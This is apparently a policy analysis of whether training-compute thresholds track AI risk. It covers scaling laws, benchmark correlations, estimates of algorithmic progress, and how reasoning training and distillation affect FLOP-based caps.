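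The argument for counting FLOP is that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error improves its performance on tasks, better performance brings dangerous capabilities, and those capabilities lead to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and its training compute as "a very imperfect proxy". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) attributes this to imperfect correlations between compute and error, error and capability, and capability and risk. These imperfections compound. If each of the three correlations were 0.9 and the deviations from them were unrelated, compute and risk would correlate at only 0.73, and compute would account for about half of the variation in risk.

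A fair test compares models released at the same time. Developers have used more compute each year and have also improved their methods, so a comparison across several years overstates the effect of compute. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Anything else that grew over those years would therefore also seem to predict capability.

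### From compute to prediction error

A language model's prediction error, or loss, measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. It is usually calculated as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of the training run. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

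L(C) = c / C^γ + h

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. The last term, h, is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate c, γ and h by training models of several sizes and fitting the curve to the results.

Suppose that γ is 0.15, h is 1.7 and the removable part of the error is 0.40 at 10^22 FLOP. Using a hundred times as much compute divides the removable part by 100^0.15, or almost exactly 2.

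| Training compute | Removable error | Total loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.40 | 2.10 | 12% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.20 | 1.90 | 15% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.10 | 1.80 | 17% |

This is the best-measured link of the four. Companies use it to forecast the loss of a large model from much smaller training runs. The gains are regular, but each one requires far more compute than the last.

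A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its training compute, but only while the algorithms and data quality stay fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which explains the numbers in the institute's draft treaty, acknowledges this limit. Two developers with different data can each have a reliable scaling law and still get different losses from the same compute.

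Even with a single recipe, the total can hide something. A fuller version of the law has separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = a / N^α + b / D^β + e

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and so does training one with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The formula generally predicts different losses for the two models, despite their equal compute. *Sloth* (2024), a paper on predicting test results, notes that an earlier forecasting method assumed that only total compute mattered.

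### From prediction error to test scores

A loss of 1.9 does not show whether a model can write a working computer virus. According to the institute's note, loss is meaningless until someone connects it to real-world capabilities, which is notoriously difficult.

Training compute predicts general test scores fairly well among models trained in a similar way. Ruan and colleagues combined the scores of 77 models on a range of standard tests. The models came from 21 families, each a set that one developer trained similarly at different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A single general measure captured nearly 80% of the differences between models. Within each family they examined, this measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² (the share of variation that the line explains) above 0.9.

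A high R² is easier to reach with few points, and many families have only three to five models. The lines also differed between families, with some developers getting more capability from each FLOP than others.

Particular abilities follow compute less regularly than average performance does. Heim and Koessler cite tasks on which larger models did worse, although on some of these performance improved again at still larger sizes. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, partly because of how people score them. Suppose a task takes ten steps and fails if any one goes wrong. As a model gradually improves at each step, its success rate on the whole task, which is the result that matters, rises much faster. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35%, and at 95% in 60%.

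Ruan and colleagues found that several of these apparent jumps follow a smooth curve, and could predict them from models weaker than the smallest Llama 2. But their forecasts start from a model's scores on simpler tests, and someone who sets a compute threshold has to decide before the model is trained and has any scores.

### How much models of the same date differ

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closest to holding the date fixed. They gathered compute figures and test scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They divided the releases into three periods of nine months to a year and estimated the effect of compute while allowing for both the period and the developer:

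ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score after a correction for guessing, and y / (1 − y) is the odds of a correct answer. Ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the right-hand side, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, but a score of 90% to only 95%, because there is less room to improve.

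Compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, and the period and the developer explained about another 20%. The unexplained 47% includes choices about data and fine-tuning, specialisation in certain subjects, and luck.

Even after allowing for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used their compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. By the equation above, two models trained with the same number of FLOP could therefore score 35% and 65%. On a test of difficult mathematics, the factor was 186. Both factors are larger than the tenfold gap between the cap that Scher and colleagues propose and the European threshold for systemic risk.

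Some of this spread comes from how the data were assembled. Many entries are versions of the same base model fine-tuned by other people, and Mertens and colleagues gave each version the base model's compute. Their scores differ although their recorded compute is the same, so compute looks like a weaker predictor than it would in a comparison of separately trained models. Among 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45% of the variation and 36% remained unexplained.

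Compute predicts performance much better when models differ widely in compute. In the full set, models near the top of the range used about 1,300 times as much compute as models near the bottom, and a difference that large outweighs most differences in method. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to their compute. Between Llama 2 70B in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025, the best score rose from 30% to 85% while compute grew about 5,000-fold. They calculate that the growth in compute could account for the whole improvement. However, that comparison spans more than a year and a half, and they used an outsider's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute because OpenAI has not published the figure.

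The relation may also be weaker among the large models that thresholds are meant to catch. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models by size, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.096 to the log-odds among the smaller half but only 0.467 among the larger half. The estimates are rough because each half has only 61 models. The researchers also left out reasoning models, whose training and use raise separate questions.

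How much the spread matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. Heim and Koessler see compute as a good basis for a threshold partly because developers cannot easily dodge it. A developer that keeps its methods and cuts its compute gets a weaker model, and the results within model families support this. But a trigger has to sort the models of different developers into those that deserve attention and those that don't, so it depends on the relation between compute and capability across developers, which is much looser. A cap depends on that relation too, because the most dangerous model below the cap will probably come from whoever uses compute best.

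### Two models with nearly the same compute

The Allen Institute for AI released the language model OLMo 7B in February 2024 and a revised version, OLMo 1.7-7B, in April. Both have about 7 billion parameters. The first trained on about 2.46 trillion tokens and the second on about 2.05 trillion, so the 6 × N × D formula gives 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP for the first and 8.6 × 10^22 for the second.

On MMLU, the older and easier predecessor to MMLU-Pro, the institute reported that the first model scored 28% and the second 52%. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The architecture had hardly changed, but the institute had drawn its training text from more sources, filtered it more strictly and finished the training on a small selection of high-quality material. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to handle multiple-choice questions, so this one test probably exaggerates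 the difference between the models.

By these estimates, the European line for general-purpose models, 10^23 FLOP, would fall between the two, with the weaker one just above it.

Scher and colleagues also chart notable models from the last few years by training compute, marking the draft treaty's two thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To show capability, they put each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in brackets after its name. The index combines the results of several tests into one number. Two of the models they discuss, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or four to five times the proposed cap.

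The chart shows which existing models the treaty would have prohibited. It is much less useful as evidence that compute predicts capability, because the scores appear only as labels and Scher and colleagues don't calculate a correlation between scores and compute. They also caution that only some of the models have confident compute estimates, because public data is lacking.

### The missing figures for closed models

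That lack of data has become a larger problem. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for most closed frontier models of 2026, the most advanced models whose developers keep the parameters private. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of July 2026, which listed 548 model configurations. One model can appear several times with different settings. Most of the parameter counts were unpublished, and Zhu could use only 58 models to check the effect of compute.

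Zhu used release date instead of size. Across the 96 configurations with results on all twelve tests, release date explained about half of the variation in a general capability score. Once Zhu controlled for date, compute seemed to explain little more of the variation.

This is only weak evidence against compute. Newer models tend to be larger, so date and compute are correlated, and 58 models are too few to separate their effects reliably. Zhu was also studying how scores on different tests rise and fall together, not how well compute predicts a score.

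Because of the missing figures, there is the least statistical evidence about the models that the legal thresholds cover. The 809 models that Mertens and colleagues studied are mostly open, many are small, and all date from before April 2025. Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP apply to the largest models, most of which are closed. Applying the published relation to those models means extrapolating beyond most of the data, in the direction where the relation seems to weaken. A regulator that can demand compute figures from developers could test the relation directly, but outside researchers cannot.

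### Tests of dangerous knowledge

General test scores matter here only if dangerous capabilities rise with them. Ren, Basart and colleagues checked this in *Safetywashing* (2024) for knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For the 21 chat models with compute figures, they calculated how closely the ranking by compute matched the ranking by score. They treat a high WMDP score as a bad result, so their correlations for it are negative; the table reverses the sign.

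| Test | What it covers | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Biology | 0.91 |
| WMDP | Cybersecurity | 0.86 |
| WMDP | Chemistry | 0.83 |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.92 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 0.62 |

Dangerous knowledge followed compute about as closely as general ability did. We would expect this if models learn hazardous facts the same way they learn other facts, by reading more text and remembering more of it. With 21 models, even the gap between 0.77 and 0.91 could easily be due to chance.

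These correlations are much higher than the 32% of Mertens and colleagues would suggest, but the two studies measure different things. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, and those that Ren and colleagues used ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. Almost any measure of size would put such a group in roughly the right order. Ren and colleagues also didn't hold the release date fixed, so some of the agreement probably reflects better methods in the newer models. Their results show that dangerous knowledge rises with scale, but not how well a FLOP count would separate two models of similar size released at about the same time.

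The test is also limited. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explains that its designers wrote questions about the precursors and components of hazardous information, or about neighbouring topics, and removed sensitive material. That made the test safe to publish, but it means a high score shows familiarity with the surrounding science. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), which argues for testing dangerous abilities directly instead of counting FLOP, objects that WMDP mainly measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a procedure. Someone who knows which chemicals react may still be unable to obtain them, purify the product or survive making it.

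Developers accept this limit too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, reports that Beam scored 62% on the 408 chemistry questions and that GLM-5.3, the best of the models it compares, scored 78%. It adds that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons. For biological weapons, the developer also tested models acting as agents and studied how much the model helped human participants. Those tests give more direct evidence of danger, but neither Ren and colleagues nor Mertens and colleagues related compute to such results, so the step from test scores to practical dangerous capability remains partly an assumption.

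### From capability to harm

The last link depends largely on things outside the model. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Both depend on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared. Many of the relevant abilities also have good uses. A model that helps scientists find new medicines might also help a terrorist find new toxins.

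More capability can reduce some risks. Heim and Koessler observe that better models make fewer mistakes, which should mean fewer accidents, but that people will also rely on them for more important work, which makes each failure more serious. They think no one can yet say which effect is stronger. Both attackers and defenders can use the same model, so its effect on cyberattacks depends partly on which side gains more.

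How dangerous a model is also depends on its safeguards. Ren and colleagues tested how well chat models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give answers it should refuse. Resistance correlated only weakly with training compute, with coefficients between −0.09 and −0.23 for three kinds of attack. A larger model probably contains more dangerous knowledge, but its size barely predicts how easily someone can extract it.

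A dangerous model may also add little to the existing danger. Beam's developer concluded that the model made no material difference to the risk of biological weapons, because people could already download models that were about as capable. A developer has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound in principle. The harm from a given capability therefore depends partly on which other models are available at the time.

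No one has measured the link between training compute and dangerous capability as a whole. In aviation, American regulators can require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and engineers can estimate this rate from long records of flights and components. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Raman, Madkour and colleagues warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that estimates for rare or novel disasters rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

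The harm from a nuclear explosion also depends on its surroundings, but the yield at least sets the scale of the blast. With a FLOP count, much of the uncertainty is about the model itself, because even its test score depends on who trained it and how.

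## Estimating how algorithmic progress changes what a fixed cap allows

OpenAI used about the same amount of training compute for GPT-3 in 2020 as for gpt-oss-20b in 2025, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU. The comparison comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI. A cap set at that amount in 2020 would have permitted both models.

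Most published estimates imply that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 within about one to four years. The range is wide partly because researchers have measured different things. It may take longer than these estimates imply, because some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

### Better designs, data and training

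The largest single saving in training compute probably came from a change of architecture, the way a model arranges its parameters and calculations. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now used in nearly all language models, replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time.

Developers also learned to divide their compute better between parameters and training text. An influential scaling law from 2020 implied that compute was best spent on large models trained on relatively little text, but a revised law in 2022 implied that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that this change alone cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four in the largest models.

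Better text may matter even more, as the two versions of OLMo 7B suggest. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) compares improvements in the model since GPT-2 with improvements in the training text since 2019. The older text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newer collection is far larger, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out pages that improve a model's performance. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation, better data produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Beren Millidge argued for a similar view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more.

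Researchers usually call all of these improvements algorithmic progress, and most of their estimates cannot separate better data from better algorithms. Either lets a developer train a more capable model under the same cap.

### How researchers estimate the rate

The basic method is to choose a level of performance and find how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early example, in which Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models and found that matching AlexNet, the best model of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The result depends on the level chosen. Better methods seem to matter little at an easy level, which early models can reach with a little more compute, but they seem to explain nearly all the progress at a hard level, which may be almost out of early models' reach.

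For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from the scaling law that has separate terms for parameters, N, and training tokens, D. They replaced both with "effective" quantities that grow as methods improve:

N_eff = N × e^(n × t) and D_eff = D × e^(d × t)

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and n and d are the rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(n + d) each year. Fitting the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 showed that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year. The study covered only how well models predicted text and left out post-training.

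Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. Developers outgrow most tests within a few years, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(C) + b

where C is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

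This estimate is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a factor of 20. A smaller k gives a larger factor because if extra compute helps less, better methods must account for more of the improvement. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the yearly factor ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its author, Scher, also led the work on the draft treaty. For each of twelve score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The median decline is 16-fold a year. An average weighted by Scher's own judgement of each level is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

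The higher figure depends heavily on a single level, an index score of 45. The line at that level is based on six models released within seven months and implies a 30,000-fold fall per year. Without that level, the weighted average drops from 57 to about 25.

A critic commenting on the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, added that developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. Scher's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold.

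### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly developers can match an earlier result with less compute. Catch-up should be fast because followers know the goal is possible, can copy published methods, and may train on a larger model's output (distillation). The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and estimated how much the most capable models gain from better methods. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, over an earlier period.

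Catch-up is the most relevant measure for a cap as long as other developers keep training larger models. If a cap held everywhere, nobody could train a new, larger model for others to imitate. Developers could still learn from existing models, but they would have to discover any further capability within the cap, so the catch-up rate would probably overstate progress.

The rate of progress remains uncertain in more recent work. In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed the published estimates and guessed that progress, including post-training, was about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Ho also criticised the 2024 study for assuming that every developer had equally good methods at a given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill had argued that this assumption could bias the estimated growth rate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

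Some other estimates are closer to the older figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It also cites researchers' estimate of about threefold, which they derived from prices for open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
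|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for a given prediction error, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | About 2 to 5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute for a given combined test score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute used to reach a given test score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted) | 2 to 200, around Scher's estimate of 20 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgement from a review of estimates | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

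### How quickly a cap loosens

Suppose that the compute needed for any capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a cap of C FLOP admits whatever once took

C × g^t

FLOP. A capability that needs R FLOP today therefore fits under the cap after

t = log(R / C) / log(g)

years. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP and a cap of 10^24, R / C is 100.

| Yearly factor, g | Years until the capability fits under the cap | What the cap admits after two years, in today's FLOP |
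|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

The highest rate is 30 times the lowest, but the waiting time differs only sixfold, so the disagreement about rates matters less than it first appears. The same arithmetic limits how much time a stricter cap can gain. Starting the cap at 10^23 instead of 10^24 would gain about two years at the threefold rate, but only ten months at the 16-fold rate.

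Some of the loosening would happen before the treaty took effect, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined, in its note on the thresholds, would take one to two years. By then, at the rate of threefold a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the institute chose the threshold. At 16-fold a year, it would achieve what took 1.6 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

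DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, almost four times the proposed cap. The critic of Scher's post expected that by September 2026 some developer would match its index score with around 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the cap.

Efficiency gains also make a cap harder to police. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for governments to monitor. After a little over five years at the sixfold rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only a week on sixteen H100 chips.

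A yield limit does not loosen in this way, because better weapon design adds little to the destruction from a given yield.

The calculation assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, although one new architecture can bring a sudden jump and a treaty might restrict research. It also assumes that developers working under the cap know the best methods, and that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls as quickly as the compute needed for a given score on general tests, which no one has measured. The assumption with the most evidence against it is that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a training run of any size.

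### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the historical gains by changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Adding published estimates for untested changes still gave a factor of less than 100 for small models. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 over roughly the same period.

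The missing gains seem to appear at larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. They extrapolated the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to the transformer would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352, dividing compute better between parameters and data by 3.7, and everything else by about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the gains from both depend on the size of the training run.

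According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so reaching the 2023 budget means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data and did not cover post-training. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the last year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

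Still, other studies support the idea that some architectures work better at large scale, and the 2024 study already included a warning that recent innovations might bring little benefit to much smaller models. If future improvements also work mainly in very large training runs, a cap will loosen more slowly than the formula predicts. For example, if progress were twofold a year instead of sixfold, the 10^26 capability would arrive after 6.6 years instead of 2.6.

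*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute, both measured on suitable scales. While A is smaller than T, capability rises in proportion to A. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't raise capability until someone uses more compute. A cap on T would then also cap capability.

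The same paper offers another explanation of the historical pattern, which is less encouraging for a cap. Developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were looking for methods that suited their growing compute. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that are effective below 10^24 FLOP. The methods that Gundlach and colleagues studied would also remain fully useful, since the draft cap is about 75 times the budget at which they calculated the large gains.

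Their result also makes past rates a poor basis for forecasts. When they compared ever larger modern transformers with LSTMs, efficiency seemed to grow by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models had a constant twofold advantage. For planning, an efficiency gain of 2 to 10 times a year seems more defensible than 60 times. At 2 to 10 times a year, the cap would block a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today for roughly two to seven years.

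### Larger developers gain too

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that better methods also help the developers with the most compute, and help them the most if Gundlach and colleagues are right. New dangerous capabilities might therefore still appear first in the largest training runs, even as older ones require less compute.

This is a good argument for a compute trigger. A government that tests the largest models could discover a new danger before most developers were able to reproduce it. If a developer has 100 times as much compute as its followers, the formula gives 4.2 years of warning at the threefold rate and 1.7 years at the 16-fold rate. The warning could be shorter in practice, because developers differ so much in efficiency that a skilled one with less compute may overtake a wasteful one with more. The government would have to use that time to prepare, since smaller developers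 could eventually train models with the same capability.

The argument is much weaker for a cap. If everyone obeys the cap, the largest training runs will be just below it, so no one gets early warning from larger models. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability could do so legally. That developer may well be one of the richest, but its wealth doesn't change when 10^24 FLOP becomes enough to reach that capability.

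### Whether a cap would slow the research

Developers need compute to find better methods as well as to use them, so a cap might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original papers gave enough information, Barnett estimated the total compute of each innovation's experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many would have been possible under various limits.

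About half of the 36 innovations could have been developed even under very strict caps, such as the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or a limit of eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways to do the same calculations, which their inventors could check without training whole models. The experiments for the original transformer ran on a single machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 25,000 times less than the draft treaty's cap.

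Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His count could understate or overstate the compute that such progress requires. It includes only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that a method works in large models. Closed companies may also need more compute for their innovations. But researchers short of compute would use it more carefully, and might turn to methods that suit small models.

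Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gains came from very few changes, the effect of a cap depends mainly on whether it would have blocked those. It would not have blocked the transformer, which had a clear advantage over the LSTM even in their small experiments. But they point out that some methods may look unpromising until someone tries them at large scale, and a cap could keep researchers from discovering those.

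A cap may restrain research more in the future. The compute used for the innovations on Barnett's list, excluding those that needed almost none, grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. However, that figure is the total compute for all the experiments behind an innovation, while the draft treaty's cap applies to each training run. Researchers could divide 10^24 FLOP among a hundred runs of 10^22, each well below the cap.

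## Accounting for capability gained in post-training and in use

Even without a more efficient training method, developers and users can get more capability from an existing model with little or no additional training compute. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, because nobody can raise the maximum yield of a finished warhead by using it differently.

Pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act, according to an article Epoch AI published with policy writers at Google DeepMind. A count of pre-training FLOP therefore covered nearly all the compute that went into a model. Developers now also rely on distillation, inference-time compute, the software around the model, and reinforcement learning for reasoning.

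Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser or picking the best of several answers. They estimated that matching the improvement from most of these techniques would have taken more than five times the training compute, and for some more than twenty times. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These estimates predate today's reasoning models.

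### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason. They give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming problems, and score its attempts. After thousands of rounds, the model works through problems at greater length and corrects more of its own mistakes.

DeepSeek applied this method to DeepSeek-V3 to make an experimental model, R1-Zero. Over 8,000 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this training used about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, one-fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. This is more than six times the draft treaty's separate cap on post-training, but it raises the model's total compute only from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

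OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, probably gained even more per FLOP. At its high setting, it scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while the older GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest level of the MATH test, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

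The equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to hundreds of models supports the same conclusion. By that equation, 10% more training compute would raise a score of 50% to only about 51%. If the equation held for GPQA, which has four options per question, moving from 48% to 77% would take roughly a hundred times as much compute.

The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o. Part of the gain comes from inference-time compute, because o1 writes much longer reasoning before it answers. Both tests also have definite answers, which suits this kind of training.

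Regulators usually count the compute used for reasoning training. The standard method, which the revoked US order used, adds pre-training and post-training compute and gives every FLOP the same weight. Equal weighting understates the effect of reasoning training. A regulator could give post-training a higher weight, but no one knows what the weight should be, because the gain depends on the quality of the base model and of the training problems.

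A legal definition also has to specify which operations count as reinforcement learning. Most of the compute can be inference, because the model has to generate attempts before the developer can use them to train it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites a project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model across computers in many places and used about four times as much compute to generate attempts as to update the parameters. A developer who reported only the updates would leave out about four-fifths of the total.

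The undercounting may shrink as reasoning training uses more compute. Epoch AI estimates that this compute has grown about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up in about four to seven months. Its growth would then have to slow, because another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute several times. Once it has caught up, reasoning training is a large part of the total, and a plain count of FLOP reflects it.

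### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute, although the exact figures are uncertain. Every previous GPT model had used more than the one before. Epoch AI attributes the change to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

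The change broke a long trend. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and another such step would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

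A ranking by training compute would thus put GPT-4.5 above its successor, and a threshold between their totals would apply only to the older model. Epoch AI thought that GPT-6 would probably not repeat this reversal. A developer can save compute this way while reasoning training takes little compute and brings large gains, but the savings shrink once reasoning training takes up much of the total compute.

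### Distillation and model-written training data

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. Ordinary pre-training shows a model only which token came next in a text. A teacher can also supply the probability it gave to every other possible token, so the student learns more from each example.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Epoch AI reports that training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used for BERT. Distillation has since become common among large developers, partly because small models are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth.

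The compute total for a student model depends on how much of its teacher's compute is counted. Suppose a developer trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using Llama 3 405B as the teacher. The student's own training takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. The teacher also processes every token, at about 2 FLOP per parameter, which adds 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Including the teacher's own training brings the total to about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

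Epoch AI finds that current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student model. This is the easiest part for a developer to report, but it leaves out the compute that produced most of what the student learned. Adding the teacher's training compute to every student's total would include the same large run in the totals of many small models, even harmless ones.

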